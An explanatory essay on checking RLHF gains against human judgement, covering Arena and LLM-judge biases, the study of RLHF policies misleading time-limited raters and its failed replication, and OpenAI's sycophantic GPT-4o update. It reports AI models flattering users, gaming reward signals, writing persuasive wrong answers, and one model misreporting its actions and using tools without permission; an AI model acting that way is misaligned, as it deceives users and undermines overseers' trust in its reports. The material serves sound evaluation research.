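The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, a gain of about 200 Elo points, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the Arena. It could also be a genuine improvement in answering open-ended questions, which a multiple-choice test can't detect. Human ratings on open-ended prompts from another source could distinguish the two. LMArena fairly objected that Arena-Hard has no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how much an actual Arena rating would rise.

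Arena still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. If a developer trains on this data, its Arena rating is no longer a fully held-out measure of human judgement, even though the votes are new.

### Win rates without voters

Arena-Hard and a similar test, AlpacaEval, replace the voters with an LLM judge. The model under test answers a fixed set of prompts (805 in AlpacaEval). The judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Developers can rerun these tests on every checkpoint, which would be impractical with human votes.

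Researchers trust both tests largely because they agree with Arena, with reported correlations of about 98%. Those correlations cover a broad range of models, from weak to strong. Comparing successive checkpoints from an RLHF run is harder, because they are close in quality and training may be pushing them towards the judge's biases. A test could rank 50 unrelated models almost perfectly and still rank two checkpoints wrongly because one writes longer answers.

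Fixed prompts also create a risk of overfitting. A team that repeatedly adjusts its training and keeps the changes that raise its AlpacaEval score gradually fits its model to 805 prompts and one judge, even if none of those prompts appear in the training data.

### Controlling for length and style

People and LLM judges both tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that then ran the Arena, adjusts for this by adding style to the regression:

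P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …))

Each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. For length,

z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

before rescaling. An answer of 520 tokens is barely longer than one of 500 by this measure (0.02), but 40 tokens against 20 is a big difference (0.33). The other features count headers, bold text and lists. The regression estimates all the β and γ values together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by β alone. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate rests on a similar idea, but passes the length difference through a function that flattens out, so that an enormous difference counts little more than a large one.

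Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, and lists had the next largest, at 0.031. If the rescaling makes one unit equal to one standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer gains 43 Arena points, which turns an even match into a 56% win rate. Adjusting for all four features lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

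The adjusted ranking estimates how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. This removes the benefit of padding, but it can also remove credit for real quality. If voters care only about completeness, and complete answers happen to be longer, the regression gives length a positive weight because it includes length but not completeness. A model that consistently gives more complete answers then loses points for them. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, noting that a worked chain of reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. The group hoped to run randomized trials. Showing voters the same content at different lengths, for example, would measure the effect of length itself.

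The adjustment also can't remove bias from a feature left out of the regression. The first version left out emotional tone, which *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) later added. Flattery or confident falsehoods could raise a score in the same way.

The length effect is harder to estimate within a single RLHF run. If a team compares only two checkpoints and the later one's answers are always 50% longer, z is the same in every comparison, and the regression fits the votes equally well whether it attributes the whole win rate to length or to quality. The Arena can estimate the length effect because it has many models and answers of varied lengths. A team with two checkpoints needs either answers whose relative lengths vary or a length weight estimated from other data. Reporting the raw and adjusted win rates together at least shows how much of the gain depends on the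 adjustment.

### Models that reward models overrate

Arena ratings can also reveal which policies a reward model overrates. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used five popular reward models to score different models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. Models with higher Arena ratings generally got higher rewards, but the reward models gave disproportionately high scores to Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model with extra preference training using SimPO, a method related to DPO. Some reward models scored it above models with much higher Arena ratings.

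The researchers measured the discrepancy with a "mismatch degree":

mismatch = |win rate by reward model − win rate by Arena scores| / max(win rate by Arena scores, 1 − win rate by Arena scores)

If the Arena scores imply that a model should win 40% of comparisons but the reward model gives it 78%, the mismatch is 0.38/0.6, or 0.63. For the SimPO model against GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch was 0.51 to 0.64 with four of the five reward models and 0.16 with the fifth. With Skywork, it was 0.64 for the SimPO model but only 0.16 for the ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it, which lacks the extra training.

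That comparison suggests that preference training raised the answers' reward-model scores more than their appeal to people, as overoptimization would. When the team scored all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection, the top 60 included many small models with similar training. The evidence is indirect, because the Arena's voters judged answers to other prompts and have their own biases, which may explain some of the mismatch.

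To correct the bias, Zhu and colleagues added a constant to the overrated model's scores, chosen so that its predicted win rate matched its Arena rating. They relabeled about 20,000 pairs of answers with the adjusted scores and retrained the reward models on them. Skywork's accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, rose from 68.7% to 73.9%, compared with 68.9% after retraining on the same pairs without the adjustment. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones before the correction and 0.6 times as often afterwards, so the correction may have turned a bias toward emojis into a bias against them.

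A reward model corrected this way has learned from Arena ratings. If a developer then trains a policy with it, a higher Arena rating is weaker evidence that the policy has improved.

### The Arena in 2026

Arena now makes more corrections than it did in 2024. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons partway through. It found two new biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, and added a term for each to its regression. It also now lists the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, which makes it harder to mistake a two-point lead for a real difference.

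Votes remain a poor test of whether answers are true. In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, which gets 25% of the weight by default. Software agents check individual claims by searching the web. About 87% of the checkable claims on the text leaderboard were true. If errors were independent, about half of answers with five such claims would contain at least one error.

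Across models, factual accuracy and human preference had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the top-rated models fell in the ranking as accuracy got more weight. Some drop is inevitable because models at the top of one ranking usually place lower on a weakly related one. Still, the weak correlation means that a policy can gain many Arena points without becoming more accurate. The agents' verdicts are also an automatic measure and have their own errors.

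Since the end of July 2026, Arena has published provisional "AutoEval" scores for new models, which come from a reward model trained on millions of past votes rather than directly from people. In a test on models released after the reward model's training data ended, the AutoEval ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with later human votes. It also picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points.

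This is strong evidence that AutoEval ranks ordinary new releases well, but much weaker evidence about a policy that a developer has optimized against a reward model trained on similar votes, since AutoEval's reward model and the developer's may share errors. Arena replaces AutoEval's scores once enough people have voted, and the later score is the one to use for measuring an RLHF gain.

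## Human raters who approve wrong answers: a finding and its failed replication

Arena's voters decide quickly and don't have to check an answer before voting for it. If people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training on their approval may make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in an experiment with paid raters, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Critics later found serious faults in the experiment, and when they corrected these faults, part of the result disappeared.

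### Correctness, approval and the training reward

The experiment separates three quantities. Correctness is whether an answer is right. Human approval is whether a rater with limited time thinks it is right. The proxy reward, which is used for training, is an automatic imitation of human approval.

Measuring correctness requires tasks with known answers, so Wen and colleagues chose reading comprehension and programming:

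| | Question answering | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | QuALITY, with passages of about 5,000 tokens | APPS, with about 34 tests per problem |
| An answer is correct if | It picks the right one of two options | The program passes every test |
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on examples | DeepSeek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on examples |
| Training reward | One of two reward models | 1 if the program passes the two easiest tests, otherwise 0 |
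| Raters | 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 10 students who knew Python |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

In question answering, the policy also had to argue for its choice. The researchers trained one reward model on about 8,500 human verdicts on such answers and arguments, and the other on about 38,700 Arena comparisons. Programming had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers used the two easiest tests as the reward. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

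The policies were then trained with PPO. The raters judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For question answering they had the full passage, and for programming they could write tests and run the code. They rated, in steps of 25%, their confidence that an answer was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct judgments.

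### More approval and more mistakes

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them:

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
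| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The raters in that setting probably also became more likely to reject correct answers. If half the answers were right, a 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers would by itself have raised overall approval by 12 points, but overall approval rose by only 6. This calculation is rough because the last column covers only some of the questions.

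Raters tried at least as hard when judging the policy after training as before. In question answering they used the full three minutes in both cases, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the raters in the two question-answering settings and for 90% in programming. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

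The raters' comments suggest how the answers misled them. The starting model's answers often contained invented, irrelevant evidence, or supported one option and then the other. The trained policy's invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments were more consistent. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program failed the rater's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full test set.

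As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness itself as the reward. Correctness rose, and raters approved far fewer wrong answers than they did when the reward imitated human approval. The problem therefore seems to come from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

A detector that reads a model's internal activations did little better than chance at identifying wrong programs from the policy trained with RLHF. It had identified them almost perfectly in a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code.

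### Comparing wrong answers to the same questions

The last column of the results table covers only questions that both the starting model and the trained policy got wrong. Without this restriction, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters approve) could rise simply because the policy had improved.

Suppose a model starts out wrong on 80 questions. Raters can easily check 40 of them and approve 20% of the wrong answers there. The other 40 are hard to check, and raters approve 60%. Training then fixes all the easy ones and changes nothing else:

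| Questions | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 easy to check | 8 of 40 | None left |
| 40 hard to check | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| All wrong answers | 32 of 80 (40%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Questions wrong both times | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The rate for all wrong answers rises by 20 points although no wrong answer has become more convincing. The last row correctly shows no change.

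Restricting the comparison to questions both models got wrong works especially well for QuALITY. With only two options, both models must have picked the same wrong one, so any difference in approval comes from the argument. But the restriction shrinks the sample from 250 questions per dataset to about 100. If each answer received one rating, the 18.3-point rise in programming would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

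### The alleged faults

Wen and colleagues presented the effect as an unintended result of a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the pipeline was standard. They had originally planned to build on the experiment. When they reran the question-answering part, their trained policies gave the same letter for about 98% of the questions, always A in some runs and always B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time. This led Chandna and colleagues to inspect the code, where they found several problems:

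- Neither reward model saw the passage during training of the policy. They received the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument. The task-specific reward model had also learned from human verdicts without seeing the passages.
- The policy saw only about the first tenth of an average passage. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set, and 86.4% in the validation set, didn't contain enough information to answer the question.
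- In programming, the code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is harder to read.

A reward model that isn't given the passage can't check an argument against it, so it can only reward arguments that sound right. A policy can't learn to answer correctly without the relevant text either. If 13.6% of the questions are answerable and the policy guesses on the rest, its best expected accuracy is 13.6% plus half of 86.4%, or about 57%. The starting model was already at about 52%, so the finding that correctness hardly improved in question answering was close to inevitable, whatever the reward. There must have been a little room for improvement, since correctness did rise when the researchers rewarded it directly.

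The paper doesn't discuss these choices. An appendix table omits the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's, so readers could easily take the omission for shorthand.

This criticism applies less to the programming result. Chandna and colleagues think the cut-off text could explain part of the effect but would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of it. A more important limitation is that the reward came from passing two easy tests, not from a reward model. Training on that reward will naturally produce programs that pass easy tests, and raters who rely on easy tests will approve them. This is a realistic picture of weak checking, but it isn't how RLHF normally works.

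### One corrected rerun

The critics corrected and reran one of the three settings, question answering with the Arena reward model. They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they made three changes:

- The policy and the reward model both received the full passage.
- Llama-3.1-8B replaced Llama-2-7B, which can't read such long texts.
- The policy reasoned before choosing an answer instead of afterwards, and the reward model got new instructions that told it to judge correctness.

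With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

Because several things had changed at once, the critics also ran a control with the new model and instructions but the old restrictions on the passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even with the old restrictions. This conflicts with the critics' summary, which attributes the reward hacking in this setting entirely to the missing text. The new model or the new instructions must also have contributed.

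The rerun included no human raters, which limits what it can say about the original finding. A policy can become more accurate and still write more convincing arguments when it is wrong. Suppose the corrected policy had misled raters as much as the original one did, with approval of wrong answers rising from 46.7% to 70.2%. These would be the results, treating those rates as if they applied to all wrong answers:

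| | Accuracy | Wrong answers that raters approve, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 52% → 50% | 22% → 35% |
| Corrected rerun, with the same approval rates | 49% → 72% | 24% → 20% |

In the second row, a user would accept fewer wrong answers overall, but each remaining wrong answer would be harder to catch. The rerun is good evidence against the claim that this kind of training fails to improve correctness, though it provides no direct evidence about whether wrong answers become more convincing.

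### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique that their experiment is a model organism, a system built to study a problem under controlled conditions, and that flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They still regard the misleading behavior as unintended because they didn't prompt the policy to deceive anyone, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. As for the shortened inputs, they say that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

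The reply's argument about the reward model has some merit, because people often judge answers without reading the source, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn from that. But in one of the earlier studies the reply cites as a precedent, the judges had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. Without such a tool, a policy can invent quotations without being penalized. The reply's argument about the policy's inputs is weaker, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not train a model on questions it usually couldn't answer, even if the software made that an easy mistake.

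Chandna and colleagues agree with the original paper that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in standard RLHF, where paid annotators supply the feedback.

The critique doesn't invalidate the human measurements, because faults in the training code don't change what the raters saw or approved. For these models, approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, so a team that tracked only approval would have reported progress. The experiment can't show how often this happens when the policy has the information it needs and the reward model can check the answer.

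### Evidence from other training runs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a case in which the policy did have the information. A shopping chatbot could see a table of product features that customers couldn't, so it was always able to tell the truth. The researchers trained one version with DPO on ratings given right after the conversation. They trained another on ratings given after the rater had learned how the purchase turned out. Then 200 people used one version or the other:

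| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once buyers knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 if the customer buys something that doesn't meet their requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If the product meets the requirement, the benefit is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The two chatbots had indistinguishable immediate ratings, although one was much worse for its users. So approval and benefit can differ for reasons other than the passage missing from the original experiment. But the training feedback came from Llama-3.1-70B playing customers, not from people, and the setup deliberately hid the facts that customers needed.

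More ordinary training pipelines provide weaker evidence in the same direction. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well three LLM raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the model's explanation. The answers came from Tulu and another family of open models, OLMo, at successive stages of training. The models' accuracy rose a lot, by up to 56 percentage points on GSM8K, but the raters became no better at spotting errors.

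The decline after DPO came mainly from wrong answers. For Tulu on GSM8K, Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that the raters had accepted without seeing an explanation. Reading the explanation led the raters to reject 71.7% of these answers before DPO and 60.2% after it.

This could be the effect that Wen and colleagues reported, appearing in models trained for general use. It could also partly reflect a change in the remaining questions, since the wrong answers at the two stages are to different questions. Sorting the answers by whether raters had accepted them without an explanation corrects for some of this difference, but perhaps not all.

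The raters were also LLMs. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 students on 40 competition math problems and found moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The students didn't compare answers from before and after DPO, so there is no direct human measurement of the decline.

### What more time, sources and expertise change

Lack of time was probably a major reason for the raters' mistakes on QuALITY. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed, but the raters had three minutes. The dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can answer these questions if they have enough time.

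*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested the effect of time directly. Participants with enough time were better at judging whether information was relevant and trustworthy, and what position it expressed. Constant access to an LLM partly offset this benefit. Among participants with enough time, those with an LLM throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, while those without one scored 44.3%. According to the paper, this difference should be interpreted with caution because the effect was modest.

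Sources can help as well, but only if people use them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions along with an LLM's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, and some with both:

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
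|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The wrong answers were so persuasive because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation undid most of that reduction. The 10-point figure may understate how much sources can help, because 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

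Participants also rejected wrong answers more often when the explanations contradicted themselves. They agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Only three explanations were contradictory, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. The result still fits the RLHF experiment, where training made arguments for wrong answers more consistent and so removed a cue that raters had used.

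An AI assistant can make raters more or less accurate, depending on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an assistant's verdict along with its evidence and reasoning did worse on the cases it got wrong than they did with no help. They showed no sign of this over-reliance when they saw only the evidence, only search results, or two opposing arguments. Developers who want raters to catch errors should therefore probably give them material to check and withhold the assistant's verdict.

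Less is known about the effect of raters' expertise. Wen and colleagues did not vary it, but they screened their raters, dropping 10 of 45 candidates for question answering and 10 of 20 for programming. They removed people who were careless or who blindly agreed with the model, so typical crowdworkers might be easier to mislead. The students in Zhu and colleagues' study had passed a math test. They judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one, a difference well within the margin of error. People who can work out a problem themselves may gain little from an explanation, but they may also be less easily misled by a persuasive one. None of these studies had experts and non-experts judge answers from before and after the same training run, which would be needed to test this for RLHF.

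## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Human approval also misled OpenAI, in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after the new version scored well on benchmarks and users liked it in a trial. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them when it should have pushed back, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Most of what is known about the episode comes from two OpenAI statements, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on May 2.

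### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

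According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how people notice sycophancy in ChatGPT more generally. Some pretended to be a second person and asked again. Others compared different releases, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism of something that ChatGPT had praised. All these methods require a second answer for comparison, so they don't help someone who reads only one reply.

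### Adding thumbs to the reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, covering questions such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal can catch failures that users notice, but not mistakes that they like.

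OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. A small example shows how changes that do little harm alone can do a lot together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, the starting policy gives both equally often, and training uses a KL penalty of β = 0.1. Two changes each add 0.3 points to the flattering answer:

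| Reward | Candid answer's lead | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| With either change | 0.2 | 12% |
| With both changes | −0.1 | 73% |

The combined reward would rise during training in all three cases, so it would give no warning. Plotting each signal separately might have helped, because the primary score would have stalled or dropped while the thumbs score climbed. OpenAI published neither the scores nor the weights of its signals.

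OpenAI gave this explanation itself and called it an early assessment. Neither of its statements reports training the model with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the signal contributed. It is also unclear whether the signal was new. The first statement describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, while the second describes the reward based on it as an addition.

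Some of the trouble began before the update, so a reward added in April can't explain all of it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders were receiving puzzling emails in March about people's incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, makes an informed guess that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. Lambert also cites a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-author of the gold reward model study, that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, which is always the case with ChatGPT's thumbs ratings.

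### A public test of a similar reward

Meta tested a comparable signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would leave a heart on an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers got one. They then trained three versions of a 70B Llama model, with the weight on hearts set to 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

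In a live A/B test, which randomly assigns users to versions, hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Each version answered at least a million prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, a million answers would earn about 1,000 hearts, so the 28% rise is about six standard errors and the 9.7% rise only about two.

Helpfulness fell more as the weight on hearts increased, while safety fell by similar amounts in both versions. Han and colleagues write that the models gained hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which understates these declines. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for the reward, the model began adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

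The farewells probably appeared because users often leave a heart to close a pleasant conversation. A reward model can then learn that goodbyes earn hearts, even if the goodbye didn't cause the heart. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, and thumbs ratings are open to the same problem because they also apply to a single answer. When labelers instead compare two answers to the same prompt, the user's mood and the stage of the conversation are the same for both, so they can't explain the choice.

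The reward model had looked excellent before the researchers used it for training. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But nobody had optimized those versions for hearts, and the correlation showed only that the model predicted hearts well. The experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but it used different feedback and a different model, and the reported results don't directly measure sycophancy.

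### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before release, OpenAI checked the finished update in several ways, including offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treated them as a proxy for usefulness. The results generally looked good, including on the evaluations that tested behavior. The evaluations could have revealed a drop in the abilities they covered, but OpenAI later concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

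The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, rather than on bad advice that an overly agreeable chatbot gives to users who mean no harm. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, and rarely treated the results as a reason to stop a launch.

Expert testers came closest to finding the problem. These experienced staff talked freely with each new model, so they weren't limited to predefined measures. Some said the update's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk for a while.

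Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The results suggested that people liked the new model. Because of these results, OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

Lambert has some sympathy for the decision. New models often feel odd in ways hard to pin down, and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. Suppose one update in ten has a serious flaw, and 90% of flawed updates make testers uneasy, but so do 30% of sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 25% chance of being flawed, up from 10%. Three in four of these updates would still be sound, so a company wouldn't want to cancel them all, but the risk is high enough to justify finding out what is bothering the testers.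 OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers' worries turn out to be right.

### Why users' approval was a weak check

The A/B test probably measured users' approval correctly, but the model had just been trained to earn the same kind of thumbs-up feedback. Although the users in the trial were new, a model that has learned what makes some people press thumbs-up will probably get others to press it too. Arena votes are a somewhat more independent check, but a model that has learned to please people can win those as well.

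A larger trial would not have solved this. Suppose users approve 90% of flattering answers and 80% of candid ones, even though the candid ones are better. If an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 30%, approval rises from 81% to 83%. With 10,000 ratings of each version, that difference is almost four standard errors, so the team would see a statistically significant improvement even though the model had got worse.

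OpenAI also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users give a thumbs-up, like the immediate ratings in the shopping-chatbot experiment, before they know how the advice will turn out. OpenAI didn't say in its statements how long the A/B test ran.

Waiting longer might not have been enough, though. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, managers overruled the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Coming back is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. Lambert, who had talked to people training models at several labs, wrote that they weren't considering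 user retention at all. Both accounts can be true if the people approving the launch considered retention but those training the models did not.

OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. Its Model Spec already discouraged the behavior, and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. Sycophancy can be tested without measuring whether users are pleased. For example, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It presents each dispute once from each side, which shows whether a model agrees with whoever is telling the story.

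### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process
- treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to expert testers
- let some users try certain models early and comment directly
- weight long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback
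- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

Later measurements suggest that sycophancy has decreased but not disappeared. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, gives OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

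*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, similarly found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. When tested through the API, the interface for software developers, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviors as positive ones in August, and about the reverse in October. A GPT-5 model graded those conversations, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. Still, a sycophancy score means little without a date and an exact model version. The November 2026 study of access modes found that the score can also depend on whether researchers use the chat interface or the API.

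Other developers' models have this problem too. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a UNESCO and University College London study in which researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers about climate. All 15 gave up a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. The study doesn't report results for individual models, so it can't show whether OpenAI's have improved more than others.

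OpenAI now publishes more about its updates than it did in April 2025, when it released the GPT-4o update without an announcement because it expected users to find it fairly subtle. In October 2025, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) added baseline evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. A year later, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reported safety evaluations for a routine update to two GPT-6 models, including tests of whether the models deceive users.

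The company has also become more willing to hold a model back. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But safety chief Saachi Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it had regressed in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

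Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra fits the promise to treat behavior as a reason to block a launch, but it was an easier case than the one in 2025 because the model did badly on tests OpenAI already had. The GPT-4o update did well on the tests, and only the testers' impressions counted against it. The Astra decision therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would now stop a popular model because a few experts felt uneasy about it.

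In November 2026, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Outside assessors may notice problems that the company's own metrics miss, as long as the assessors can choose what to look for.

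## How to check an RLHF gain against held-out human judgements

Outside assessors or the developer's own staff can check whether an RLHF run has improved a model by asking people who played no part in the run to judge its answers. Suppose a team trains a chatbot with RLHF, and an LLM judge picks the new model's answer over the old model's in 62% of pairs. The judge may share the reward model's weaknesses, just as two reward models trained on different halves of one dataset can share weaknesses, so the team wants to know whether people also prefer the new model.

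### Designing the comparison

The team first needs a claim that human votes could prove wrong, such as "On questions like those our customers ask, people who use chatbots at work prefer the new model's answers to the old model's more than half the time." The team should also name the smallest gain worth having, such as a 55% win rate, which corresponds to about 35 Elo points.

Before training starts, the team sets aside test prompts and removes any that are near-copies of training prompts. It keeps the test prompts out of everything that shapes the model, including the choice of training settings and of the final checkpoint. The raters must not have labeled the training data, because their votes might then show only that the model had learned their tastes.

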